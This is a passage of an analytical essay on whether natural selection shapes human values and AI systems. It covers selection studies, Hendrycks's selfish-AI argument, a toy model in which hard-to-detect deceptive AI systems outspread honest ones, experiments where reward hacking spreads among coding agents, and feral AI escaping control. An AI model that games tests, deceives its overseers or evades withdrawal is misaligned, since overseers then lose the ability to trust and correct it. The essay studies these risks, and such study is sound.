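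If a value has a heritability of 0.4 and a selection differential of 0.05 standard deviations, its average moves by 0.02 standard deviations per generation. At 25 years per generation, a change of one standard deviation takes 50 generations, or 1,250 years.

A selection differential of 0.05 is plausible. The differential equals the correlation between the value and the number of children, multiplied by the ratio of the standard deviation of family size to its mean. If people have two children on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4, a correlation of 0.07 produces a differential of about 0.05, and that correlation explains only half a percent of the variance in family size.

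The calculation for 50 generations assumes that heritability, selection and the environment stay the same. That is a strong assumption, since fifty generations ago was the eighth century. Even over a few decades, the predicted response may not appear. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* (2025) points out that selection strongly favors women who have children early, yet European and American women had their first child increasingly late in the second half of the twentieth century. Education, contraception and careers outweighed any effect of selection.

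### Selection on genes that go with schooling

Polygenic scores let researchers look for selection on genes directly, by checking whether people with higher scores have more or fewer children. The best of these studies are about education.

In *Genetic evidence for natural selection in humans in the contemporary United States*, Beauchamp (2016) studied selection on genetic scores among Americans of European ancestry born between 1931 and 1953. The scores covered education, height, body mass index, cholesterol, blood sugar, schizophrenia and, for women, age at first menstruation. The clearest result was selection against the education score, at a rate that would reduce schooling by about a month and a half per generation. Beauchamp cautions that this rate cannot be projected beyond one generation. In their commentary *When genes and environment disagree*, Courtiol, Tropf and Mills (2016) also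 warn against misinterpretation. Actual schooling rose over the same period because social changes had a much larger effect than genetic ones.

Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, examined 109,120 Icelanders. Women whose genetic score for education was one standard deviation higher had, on average, 0.084 fewer children and had their first child about seven months later. The effect on men was smaller. The difference in family size disappears when children born to women aged 21 or younger are excluded. The average score fell by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade. Because the score captures only a small part of the genetic influence on education, the researchers estimate that the full genetic component may be falling by 0.028 standard deviations per decade.

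By one estimate, biological selection would lower IQ by 0.3 points per decade. In the mid-twentieth century, measured IQ was rising ten times as fast.

Kong and colleagues suspect that the score partly reflects long-term planning and a willingness to wait for rewards, which are closer to values than education is. Among women with the same amount of schooling, those with higher scores still had fewer children, so the score must reflect something besides years in school. If that something is patience, selection is slowly making Icelanders less patient by disposition. The study did not test patience, so this remains a guess.

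The largest of these studies, *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* (Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui, 2022), used data on 409,629 people in UK Biobank, a health database. Of the 33 polygenic scores it examined, 23 showed signs of selection. The averages of several scores shifted by about 5% of a standard deviation over 30 years of births, though emigration and differences in who volunteered could explain some of that. Correcting for differences between the volunteers and the general public raised the estimated effects of selection by 48% on average.

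Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui explain the pattern with economics. People who could earn more lose more income when they take time off for a child, but they can also afford more children. Among poorer people, the lost income has the larger effect, so genes associated with higher earnings become rarer. Among richer people, the two effects roughly balance. Consistent with this, selection was strongest among people with low incomes and little education, and it reversed among mothers who had their first child at 22 or later.

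They also considered whether selection acts on motives. Self-described risk-takers had different family sizes from other people, but accounting for this hardly changed the results for the 33 scores. Genes for wanting children could not easily explain why selection was weaker among the rich and educated. If the economic explanation is right, selection depends on wages and childcare, and a change in either could weaken or reverse it within a generation.

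Hugh-Jones and Edwards (2024), in *Natural Selection Across Three Generations of Americans*, come closest to measuring selection on genes linked to values. They tested 68 genetic scores in 8,827 white Americans, including those for religious attendance, risk tolerance and adventurousness. None of those three showed clear selection. The five that did were for age at first birth, education, ADHD, self-rated health and smoking. The sample was small and the scores were imprecise, so the study could easily have missed weak selection on religious attendance.

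But they also found that patterns of selection were similar in the respondents' generation, their parents' and their children's, so small changes might add up. Even so, education and IQ rose and people had children later, while the genes associated with these traits became less common.

Almost all this evidence comes from people of European ancestry. *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans* notes the lack of data on African and Asian populations. This gap is serious because most of the world's children are born in Africa and Asia.

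### Surveys of what people value

Other researchers compare people's stated values with their family sizes, without using genetic data. This measures values more directly, but does not show whether children resemble their parents because of genes or upbringing.

In *Differential fertility makes society more conservative on family values*, Vogl and Freese (2020) found that respondents to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, were more likely to oppose abortion and same-sex marriage if they had more siblings. To measure how much this affected overall opinion, they reweighted the survey so that a family with six children counted no more than a family with one. In the 2004–2018 data, reweighting lowered the share of respondents opposed to abortion from 57% to 53%, and the share opposed to same-sex marriage from 41% to 38%.

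The true effect of family size is probably larger than this comparison shows. The comparison leaves out people who never had children, since they have no sons or daughters in the survey. In the survey's older generation, 14% of people were childless, and they were the least opposed to abortion and same-sex marriage.

Even so, persuasion had a much larger effect, and it did not require a new generation. Opposition to same-sex marriage fell from 58% to 25% in the same 14 years, a drop about eleven times the effect of family size.

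Selection also seems to favor a narrow set of beliefs about sex and the family, rather than conservatism as a whole. Views on taxes, immigration and guns had little to do with family size, and people from larger families were sometimes less conservative. Religiosity and education together explain most of the link between family size and views on abortion and same-sex marriage.

Populations also grow at different rates in different countries. Akaliyski, Bowen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic processes constrain global growth in gender egalitarianism*, tracked support for women's equality in education, work and politics across 78 countries. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average country's score rose from 52.1 to 62.5 between 1995 and 2022, but the average score among the world's adults rose only from 52.7 to 55.2. Populations had grown fastest where support was lowest. If each country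 had kept its 1995 share of the world's adults, the average adult's score would have reached 57.0.

Within countries, women with less egalitarian views had more children and had them earlier. Early births matter because the children grow up and answer surveys sooner. A group that has children at 20 produces three generations in 60 years, while a group that has them at 30 produces two, even if their families are the same size.

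General political position has a much weaker link to family size. Fieder and Huber (2018), in *Political Attitude and Fertility*, analyzed surveys of 152,380 people in 100 countries. Overall, people at both political extremes had more children than those in the middle, especially people on the far right. But political position explained only 0.15% of the differences in family size, and 70 of the countries showed no clear link. People on the left had more children in eight countries, as did people on the right in another eight.

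The direction of selection can also change quickly. In the United States, people at both political extremes had large families in the 1970s and 1980s, but the left lost this advantage in the 1990s. Fieder and Huber studied two larger surveys for *Demography leads to more conservative European societies* and found that conservatives had more children in most European countries. The worldwide and European surveys in their 2018 paper asked people to place themselves between left and right, and Hatemi and colleagues found no genetic influence on answers to questions worded this way. So even if one group on this scale has more children, the gene pool might not change much.

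### Groups that teach their values

A religious community can pass on its values without passing them on genetically. Suppose a group makes up 1% of the population. Each couple in the group raises six children, or three per parent, and 80% of the children stay. Everyone else has so few children that each generation is 70% as large as the last. Children who leave the group join the majority and adopt its family size.

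| Generation | Group | Everyone else | Group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 99.0 | 1% |
| 1 | 2.4 | 69.9 | 3% |
| 2 | 5.8 | 50.4 | 10% |
| 3 | 13.8 | 38.7 | 26% |
| 4 | 33.2 | 35.4 | 48% |

The group roughly catches up in four generations, or about a century. In the breeder's example, four generations moved the average by less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

The Amish of North America have grown roughly as fast as the group in the table, doubling about every 20 years. But they are about a tenth of a percent of Americans, so they would need around two more generations than that group to reach the same share of the population, even if the rest of the country shrank as fast as in the example and let in no immigrants.

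The group's share of the population depends as much on how many of its children stay in the group as on how many are born. If only half stayed, the group would still grow by 50% per generation, but so many people would leave for the majority that the group's share would level off at about 35%. If 80% stayed, its share would level off at about 74%.

The example also assumes that nobody converts to the group, that birth rates and the share of children who stay never change, and that the group can find enough land, work and housing. But birth rates do change. *Religion and Fertility in Western Europe* describes the argument that Catholics once had larger families than Protestants because their church forbade contraception, and that the gap closed as Catholics stopped following the rule. A group that reached a quarter of the population would find it harder to stay isolated, and its members might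 start to want what their neighbors have.

### Rowthorn's religiosity gene

Children who leave a religion still carry their parents' genes. The economist Robert Rowthorn published a model of the consequences in 2011, and *Models of Cultural Niche Construction with Selection and Assortative Mating* describes and adapts it. In the model, some people carry a gene that makes them more likely to be religious. Believers marry only believers, and people can switch between belief and unbelief at rates that depend on their genes. How many children people have depends only on whether they believe.

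Rowthorn concluded that if believers keep having more children and mostly marry one another, the gene will eventually predominate, even if many people leave the religion. He called this cultural hitchhiking, because the gene spreads along with a custom that raises fertility but does not raise fertility itself.

For example, suppose believers have 1.5 times as many children as everyone else, and some people carry a gene that disposes them toward religion. Among people raised religious, 20% of carriers and 40% of non-carriers leave, and nobody converts. Carriers have children only with other carriers. At the start, half of the population carries the gene, and half of each group is religious. After ten generations, 74% carry the gene, but only 32% are religious. After twenty, 94% carry it and 38% are religious. The religion can therefore lose followers for centuries while the disposition toward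 it spreads.

The model shows only that this could happen. Nobody has found a gene like the one in Rowthorn's model, and if thousands of variants each have a tiny influence on religiosity, each will spread slowly. The model also assumes that the gap in family size lasts for many generations, but the gap between Catholics and Protestants did not last that long.

### Heritable family size and cultural drift

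If parents pass on a tendency to have many children, selection should eventually raise birth rates. Collins and Page added this effect to the United Nations' population forecasts in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (2018). The UN forecasts assume that fertility in countries with low birth rates tends toward a fixed long-term level. In Collins and Page's model, children from large families make up a growing share of each generation and partly share their parents' tendency to have more children. With a heritability of 0.3, world fertility starts rising again around 2060 and reaches 2.21 children per woman in 2100 instead of 1.82.

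The assumption has some support. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* cites a Canadian survey in which the correlation between a woman's number of siblings and her number of children was as high as 0.32, although other researchers considered such links trivial.

But the model fits the recent past poorly. If heritable fertility were strong enough to raise birth rates in this way, it should have been raising them in rich countries for decades, but they mostly fell. Inheritance also cannot raise fertility above that of the most fertile group. If half of all couples had 1.9 children, the rest had 1.3, and children copied their parents perfectly, the average would climb toward 1.9 and the population would still shrink.

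Hanson discusses the forecast in *How Long Will Population Fall?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. His colleague Caplan is among those who expect selection to end the fall in population fairly soon. Hanson points out that Collins and Page assume fertility would stop falling near replacement level even without selection, while other researchers think it could go far lower. At replacement level, each generation just replaces itself. Either Collins or Page replied on the blog that this was a fair question. According to the reply, their paper's point was that heritability works against the decline, and more research is needed on how strongly culture pushes the other way.

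Hanson offers a broader explanation for falling birth rates, which he calls cultural drift. A family can copy a neighbor's recipe or farming method and keep it if it works, but it cannot by itself change what a whole society admires, such as long education, late marriage or small families. Selection can act on these shared norms only when entire cultures grow or die out. In the past, there were thousands of small cultures, and war, famine and disease often destroyed those with harmful norms. Hanson argues that today there are far fewer cultures, they are rich and mostly at peace, and their norms change faster than ever, so norms can drift far from those that would sustain a culture.

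He uses "drift" to mean change that selection does not correct, whether or not it happens by chance. He expects it to continue until the population of the dominant culture shrinks and insular groups with many children, such as the Amish and ultra-Orthodox Jews, become dominant in its place. He compares this to the rise of Christianity in the Roman Empire.

The argument plausibly explains why low birth rates could persist for a long time, but it is less convincing as a forecast of who will take over. Cultures also grow by winning converts, and the culture with few children has so far been good at attracting other cultures' children through schools, films and jobs. Insular groups depend on the surrounding society for medicine and markets, which they would have to run themselves if that society shrank enough. Rich societies might also find ways to raise birth rates within a century. And values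 that Hanson would call maladaptive, such as giving more care to two children instead of having six, may still be good.

### Set against singularity forecasts

The table shows some of these findings in a common measure. The conversion is based on the assumptions that a generation lasts 25 years and that opinions follow a bell curve, even when a survey offers only yes or no as answers.

| Change | Standard deviations per generation | Years for one standard deviation |
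|---|---|---|
| Left–right position worldwide (Fieder and Huber), if 40% heritable | 0.01 | 2,300 |
| The example of the breeder's equation | 0.02 | 1,250 |
| Genetic effect on schooling in Iceland (Kong and colleagues) | 0.04 | 650 |
| Effect of family size on US views of abortion (Vogl and Freese) | 0.09 | 280 |
| All change in US views of same-sex marriage, 2004–2018 | 1.6 | 16 |

The first row overestimates the speed of change because it assumes a linear relationship between politics and family size, while the survey found more children at both ends of the political scale. The abortion figure includes the effects of upbringing as well as genes.

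If half of people hold a value today, 50.6% would hold it by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity, at the rate in the breeder's example. At the rate for abortion, 52.7% would. After the 350 years of Thorstad's slow-growth illustration, 61% would hold it at the slower rate and 90% at the faster one.

A merger in the next few decades would interrupt biological selection when it had barely begun to change the values of people now alive. It would interrupt the growth of insular groups only if those groups took part, and many of them are already wary of new technology.

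## Whether AI systems and human-AI combinations evolve by natural selection

AI companies release new models every few months, and starting another copy of a model takes seconds. If natural selection acts on AI systems, it could therefore change their values much faster than biological selection changes human values. It could also affect human values if people and AI systems come to depend on each other so closely that they succeed or fail together.

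### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will make the most influential AI systems selfish, even if many developers try to prevent it. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI systems vary, because companies, armies and individuals adapt them to different tasks.
2. New systems resemble older ones, because developers copy code, adjust existing models, reuse training data and imitate rivals.
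3. Some systems spread more than others.
4. So AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, and natural selection acts on them.
5. Natural selection tends to favor selfish traits.
6. So the systems that spread most will tend to be selfish.

A system is selfish in Hendrycks's sense if its behavior helps it spread at others' expense, regardless of its intentions. Software that takes over somebody's job can count as selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which restates the argument, also counts an AI that helps people build smarter but less understandable AIs, because this reduces human control. Because this definition is so broad, step 6 is alarming only if selection also favors traits such as deception and the pursuit of power.

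Hendrycks thinks AI systems will evolve by natural selection. Suppose one company tells its AI agents never to break the law, while a rival only tells its agents not to get caught breaking it. The rival's agents have more options, so they will generally do better, and other companies will copy them. A system that half the office depends on is also more likely to be running next year than one that anybody can switch off. And a system that only seems useful may sell as well as one that is actually useful.

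Hendrycks argues that competition drives selection among AI systems. A company that checks every decision its AI makes will lose business to one that doesn't, and armies put the same pressure on each other. As evidence, he points to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. Its programmers could read and explain its rules, but nobody fully understands the far more capable systems that came later. This shows that developers will give up transparency to gain ability, but not that they will accept systems that work against them.

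Evolution sometimes produces kindness too, mostly toward relatives or those likely to return a favor. Hendrycks doubts that this will make AI systems kind to people, because people are not related to them and may eventually have little to offer them.

### Domesticated AI

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs also meet the conditions: they vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. But breeders usually kill a dog that attacks people, or stop it from reproducing, so most breeds have become friendly and obedient. Hendrycks needs only Lewontin's broad definition to reach step 4, but step 5 depends on a narrower definition that covers only blind selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces.

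Boudry and Friederich think AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. They add that domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since some people breed fighting dogs and an army could breed AI systems for killing.

They argue that AI development is only marginally Darwinian in other ways. Engineers make large, deliberate changes, whereas genes mostly change in small random steps. Companies also borrow ideas from one another, so a new model may have dozens of "parents", and the lines of descent become too tangled for selection to work easily.

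Boudry and Friederich reply that competition can make products safer. Airlines, for example, compete fiercely, and passengers avoid dangerous ones. When a bomb destroyed a Pan Am plane over Lockerbie in 1988, the security failures that came to light contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. They concede that AI has many more uses than aircraft and is harder to understand.

A bigger difference is that everybody notices a plane crash, but a company loses no customers when an AI system it sold successfully deceives its owner. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system must already be selfish to hide its selfishness, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. That is a good reply if the system is hiding something deliberately, but selection can also produce deception without intent. Moths came to look like bark because birds ate the ones that didn't, and people who withdraw every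 system they catch lying might similarly select for systems whose lies are hard to catch.

### A small model

In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks, who put the probability of doom above 80%, had not built a formal model. Cowen wanted a model that assumes people copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least at first, and can use contracts to give AI systems incentives to do good work, as they do with human employees.

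A very simple model with Cowen's first assumption shows what the dispute depends on. Suppose selfish systems seem more useful than honest ones, so that people would make 1 + s copies of a selfish system for every copy of an honest one. But in each round, people catch a share d of the selfish systems and withdraw them before anyone copies them. Selfish systems then become more common if

(1 + s) × (1 − d) > 1

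People can stop the spread by catching just over 9% of selfish systems per round if s is 10%, or about 17% if s is 20%. These are modest targets, which favors Boudry and Friederich's position.

But some selfish systems may be harder to catch than others. Suppose s is 10%, and people catch half of the clumsy selfish systems but only 5% of the subtle ones. For every copy an honest system leaves, a clumsy one leaves 0.55 and a subtle one leaves 1.045. The clumsy ones soon disappear. If the population starts with one subtle system for every 999 honest ones, subtle systems become as common as honest ones after about 157 rounds, or three years if each round takes a week. At first, people would catch fewer selfish systems every week, and they might conclude that domestication was working.

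Selection would not get this far if developers learned to recognize the subtle systems, or if a system's copies did not inherit whatever made it subtle.

### How close blind selection is

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AI systems "went feral", meaning that they copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing power and money. Someone could set this up on purpose, or systems could escape by accident. They add that even escaped systems might not evolve blindly, since intelligent systems could plan their own successors. But planning does not stop selection. In the earlier example of AI designers, a preference for expansion spread because the designers who had it built more successors, even though they planned every one.

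In *Evolvable AI* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They believe that AI development is moving toward ecosystem scenarios. Boudry disagrees in a reply, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*

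The Darwin Gödel Machine is a system that improves AI coding agents. It picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests whether the new version codes better. Agents that score well are used to produce more versions. Boudry points out that humans chose the tests, so this is still breeding rather than natural selection. By contrast, nobody sets a goal in Tierra, a simulated world where programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasitic programs evolved there, and other programs evolved defenses against them.

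Müller and his co-authors also think the comparison with farm animals is too comforting. Farmers bred cows for milk and sheep for wool, which did not make the animals harder to control. AI developers select for intelligence, and humans control animals mainly because humans are more intelligent. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better at chess than any human without becoming harder to control. The comparison is weak because a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent that can write code and rent servers has the means to copy itself.

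He has a better answer to their point about open models, which anyone can download and change. Thousands of medieval farmers bred crops and dogs without a central plan, and that was still domestication. If many people want different things from AI, selection is also less likely to push every system in the same direction.

Both sides expect feral AI systems to be hard to eliminate. An imperfect method of destroying them would favor those that can evade it, just as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria. Boudry finds it plausible that some systems will eventually go feral, and he expects a contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins for good. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller et al., 2026) appeals to the precautionary principle, which holds that people should not wait for certainty before taking affordable steps to prevent serious or irreversible damage.

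Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have measurable criteria for when a group of AI agents has become able to evolve. Without such criteria, the two sides could disagree about whether the same system is still domesticated.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Behavior can spread among AI agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing each experiment's design and predictions in advance. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests for each problem expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code just to pass a test, and to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code just to pass a test, for example by returning the wrong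 answer whenever it recognized the faulty test.

Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then let agents read a record of their teammates' work, which labeled code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats only partly prevented this. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated.

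Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors. Vaid planted a single cheater in each network. On the first problem, 11% of agents cheated in the first round after the cheater's work became visible, and 30% did three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2% of the time. Warnings from honest agents kept the figure at 12% instead of 30%.

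The cheaters left no more copies than the honest agents did. If we count agents, the selection term of the Price equation is therefore zero, and the entire change is in the transmission term, as it was for the singers in Nettle's simulation who misremembered their songs. The spread of cheating looks like an epidemic, and a graph of it could easily be mistaken for one of natural selection.

The agents in each network also ran the same model with the same fixed weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves. The cheaters and the honest agents differed only in the information they had received, so a new team started from fresh copies of the cheaters would have behaved just like one started from fresh copies of the honest agents.

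Memory can preserve some of that difference, but Vaid found that it fades quickly. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated on the next 70% of the time if the conversation continued, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

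We could instead count the cheats as the things that reproduce. Accepted cheats led to more imitations than rejected ones, which resembles cultural selection. *Mind Viruses*, another 2026 paper, studies ideas that spread and evolve this way, with AI agents as their hosts. Some agents saved an idea in files that remained after their memories were cleared, so it could outlast any conversation. The idea did not spread to agents that had received an explicit warning about such ideas.

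Outside controlled experiments, it is harder to tell how much agents influence one another. The technology site tbreak describes a group of research agents that had solved 37 problems honestly when one of them found a way to submit fake proofs. The trick spread through a shared library, and the group cleared the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected but could not stop the others. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a case in which agents shared exploits on a message board, but cautions that they probably found the board because they were already looking for ways to cheat.

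### From copied behavior to descent

Copied behavior would become selection with descent only if it affected which models come next, which could happen through training. If a company trains its next model on work that passed the tests, and some of that work passed by cheating, the new model may cheat even when it works alone. Vaid calls this an important open problem.

Customers' choices can also select for cheating, because models differ. In Vaid's experiments, a single accepted cheat in the record led gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, to cheat 96% of the time, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Suppose a company compares two such models only by how many tests they pass, and one test in a hundred is faulty. If the models are otherwise equally good, the dishonest one scores about one percentage point higher, and the company buys more of it. The difference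 is in the models' weights, so every copy has it, and these purchases would select for cheating even though the company never wanted a model that cheats.

The effect in this example is small, and a company that read the honest model's reports would prefer that model. Vaid also mentions a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so which model cheats more may depend on the task. But the example shows that the comparison with dogs is incomplete, because a breeder can see what the dog does, while companies increasingly let automated tests decide which AI work to accept.

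### When two organisms become one

Some biologists think selection could come to act on humans and AI together. Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, compare this with the origin of complex cells. Two microbes that had reproduced separately became so dependent on each other that they could only reproduce together. They had become one evolutionary individual, a unit that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits as a whole. One microbe gave rise to the nucleus, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey and Hochberg suggest that AI may become "a core architectural element of an emerging collective individual" (quoted in Santa Fe Institute, *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?*, 2025).

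Human-AI combinations could start to evolve by natural selection without anybody intending it. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes an experiment with red and green bacteria that lived together in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours, researchers picked 30 of the communities and used two samples from each to start the next 60. When they picked at random, the green cells, which grow faster, had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they picked the communities closest to an even mix, both colors survived.

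Selection on whole communities had overcome selection on cells, although the bacteria could reproduce as communities only through the researchers' rule. Rainey calls such a rule a scaffold, and expects that, with enough time, the cells would evolve ways of keeping the mix without the rule. A law or custom could be a scaffold for people and AI, for example if every child received an AI system copied from the parents' own.

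### Three routes to a combined individual

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey sets out three ways in which AI could become part of human evolution.

| Route | What reproduces | What passes on | What selection acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent AI | Humans only | Human genes and culture | Humans, in surroundings that AI shapes |
| AI lineages | Humans and AI systems, separately at first | Human genes, and each AI system's design | Each partner, and later the partnership |
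| Inherited AI | People together with their AI systems | Human genes, and an AI system derived from the parents' | The combination |

Today's large models fit the description of persistent AI, since they change through retraining but have no offspring. They can still exert ordinary biological selection pressure on people. Suppose half of all people are cautious and half are bold, and everyone has an AI adviser that encourages either caution or risk. People whose adviser suits their temperament raise three children each, and the others raise one. If a company gives the cautious adviser to 80% of people at random and the bold one to the rest, cautious people average 2.6 children and bold people 1.4. If children take after their parents, the share of cautious people rises from 50% to 65% in one generation.

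AI lineages would copy themselves, vary and evolve on their own, and then form partnerships with people. The partners' interests might conflict. An AI system that passes from parent to child does well only if the family does, but one that can jump from user to user may spread even if it harms them. Rainey gives the example of contagious cancers. The facial tumors of Tasmanian devils descend from the cells of another devil and pass from one animal to the next as a separate lineage.

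A person and an AI come closest to being a true combined individual when children inherit the AI. Suppose half of the advisers in the example encourage caution and half encourage risk, and people start out with one at random. Cautious and bold people now have two children each on average, and neither adviser does better than the other. But if children inherit both their parents' temperament and adviser, well-matched pairs rise from 50% of the population to 75% in one generation and 90% in two. No temperament or adviser has become more common, so selection has acted only on the combination. If each child received an adviser at random instead, the share of matched pairs would stay at 50%.

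### What would happen to human values

A merger of this kind would move selection to a new level without ending biological selection. People would still pass on their genes, but which genes spread would depend partly on how well their carriers worked with AI. If people who follow their AI's advice without arguing raised larger families, for example, selection would favor people who don't like to argue.

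Humans would not necessarily be the dominant part of a human-AI combination. Genes stopped being copied independently when they joined into chromosomes, and most cells in an animal's body can't produce a new animal. Rainey warns that humans could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate, and that having invented AI would not protect them.

Rainey also suggests that businesses may already provide conditions that help a combined individual form. Companies vary and compete, but they don't ordinarily reproduce in the evolutionary sense, and as Yudkowsky argued, a spin-off resembles its parent only loosely. If each spin-off keeps half of what is distinctive about its parent, only 6% is left after four generations. An AI system that contained the company's routines, training and ways of making decisions could be copied almost exactly. If 99% were kept each time, 96% would be left after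 four generations. Competition could then favor companies that are good at producing similar companies. These companies would hire, train and keep people who fit in with their AI. This would change which values are useful at work, but it would change human genes only if it also affected who had children.

### The missing conditions

The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) notes that Rainey is not predicting any of this. Selection could act on human-AI combinations only if the combinations themselves met Lewontin's conditions.

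Resemblance between parent and offspring is the condition furthest from being met. Children sometimes get a parent's old phone or share a subscription, but they mostly use the same few models as everybody else. A woman's AI assistant is therefore about as similar to her neighbor's as to her daughter's. Companies also replace models quickly. If they release a new version every six months, a human generation of 25 years will span fifty versions. A family could pass down its own records and settings from one version to the next, but these would preserve a resemblance only if they kept affecting the AI's behavior.

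It is also unclear whether differences between AI systems affect how many children people have. According to heise online's *Are humans and AI merging to form an "evolutionary individual"?*, Rainey and Hochberg point out that AI already influences how people choose partners. That gives selection an opportunity to act, but it isn't evidence that some person-AI combinations leave more descendants than others. People also still decide which AI systems to copy, so AI lineages can't yet be the partners that this route requires.

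Even if all the conditions held, the result might not be a merger in Kurzweil's sense. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, points out that an evolutionary individual need not be a single mind. A woman and her inherited AI assistant could reproduce as a unit while she kept her own thoughts and wishes. A brain implant, by contrast, may become part of someone's mind but does not pass to their children.

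Rainey worries that somebody could deliberately create the missing conditions. A government could require every child to carry an AI system derived from the parents', much as the researchers decided which bacteria founded the next communities. The rule would have to last for many generations to have much effect, and it would be easy to break. If children picked a different assistant when they grew up, the inherited line of AI systems would end with them.

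## Whether values could be fixed so that selection no longer changes them

Human families rarely pass on their values exactly. Digital minds could copy theirs much more faithfully. If every mind held the same values and every copy kept them, those values would stay the same no matter which minds copied themselves most. Writers use the term lock-in for values or institutions that persist for an extremely long time. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that lock-in will become technically possible once AI can do any job at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They think institutions run by such AI could pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They say much less about whether anyone would want this.

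### Exact copies and stored judges

The simplest way to protect a file is to keep several copies and trust the majority. Suppose each copy of a bit has a 1% chance of damage between checks, and the copies are damaged independently. With three copies, the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 checks. With five it is wrong about once in 100,000, and with eleven about once in two billion. More efficient codes achieve the same reliability with less storage. Calculations can be protected in the same way if several machines run each step and pass on the most common answer. The number of machines needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a calculation of 10^18 steps needs just 1.5 times as many machines per step as one of 10^12.

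A fire can destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would also keep copies all over the world and replace any it lost. Only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all.

Diseases evolve because cells and viruses sometimes miscopy their DNA or RNA, which gives selection new variants to act on. Finnveden and colleagues point out that error correction would remove nearly all such variation from software. AI systems would still vary somewhat, because those in different places would learn different things.

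Values also have to apply to situations nobody foresaw. The people who wrote the Bible left no record of what they would have thought about gene editing, and nobody can ask them. But an institution could store whole minds, either uploads of its founders or AI systems that had spent years learning what the founders wanted. When a hard case came up, the institution would start a fresh copy of a stored mind, explain the facts and ask for a ruling. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

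### How goals could still drift

Error correction ensures that a computer runs a mind's program correctly, but a mind that runs correctly can still change what it wants. An AI that acts in the world has to keep learning. Engineers might keep its goals separate from everything else it knows, but human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking. If an AI's values are spread out in the same way, new experiences could occasionally shift them.

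Goals also depend on concepts, which can change. Suppose an AI's goal is to preserve democracy, and it understands democracy as one vote per person. Once people can copy themselves, it has to decide whether a thousand copies get a thousand votes, and its original goal may not determine the answer.

A fresh copy of a stored judge has the same problem, because it must learn a lot about the changed world before it can rule on anything. Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting many copies, giving each the facts and arguments in a different order, and comparing their conclusions. Copies that know less could also supervise copies that know more.

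These methods work well against random drift. If each of 101 judges independently has a 30% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong in fewer than 2 of 100,000 cases. But if some argument has a 60% chance of misleading each judge, the majority is wrong 98% of the time. Voting therefore offers no protection against an argument that most of the judges find convincing. It may also be unclear whether the argument corrupted the judges or they learned something from it.

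An institution that feared drift enough could refuse to consider such arguments, or even halt philosophy and then technology so that no new questions came up. Finnveden and his co-authors are most confident that lock-in is feasible for a civilization that stays on Earth and is willing to stagnate. They think an institution that kept learning could probably prevent drift too, but they cannot rule out every source of it.

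All of this assumes that people can give AI systems the values they intend, which nobody can yet do reliably. If people fail, the values that get locked in may be ones no human chose.

### Bostrom's case for a singleton

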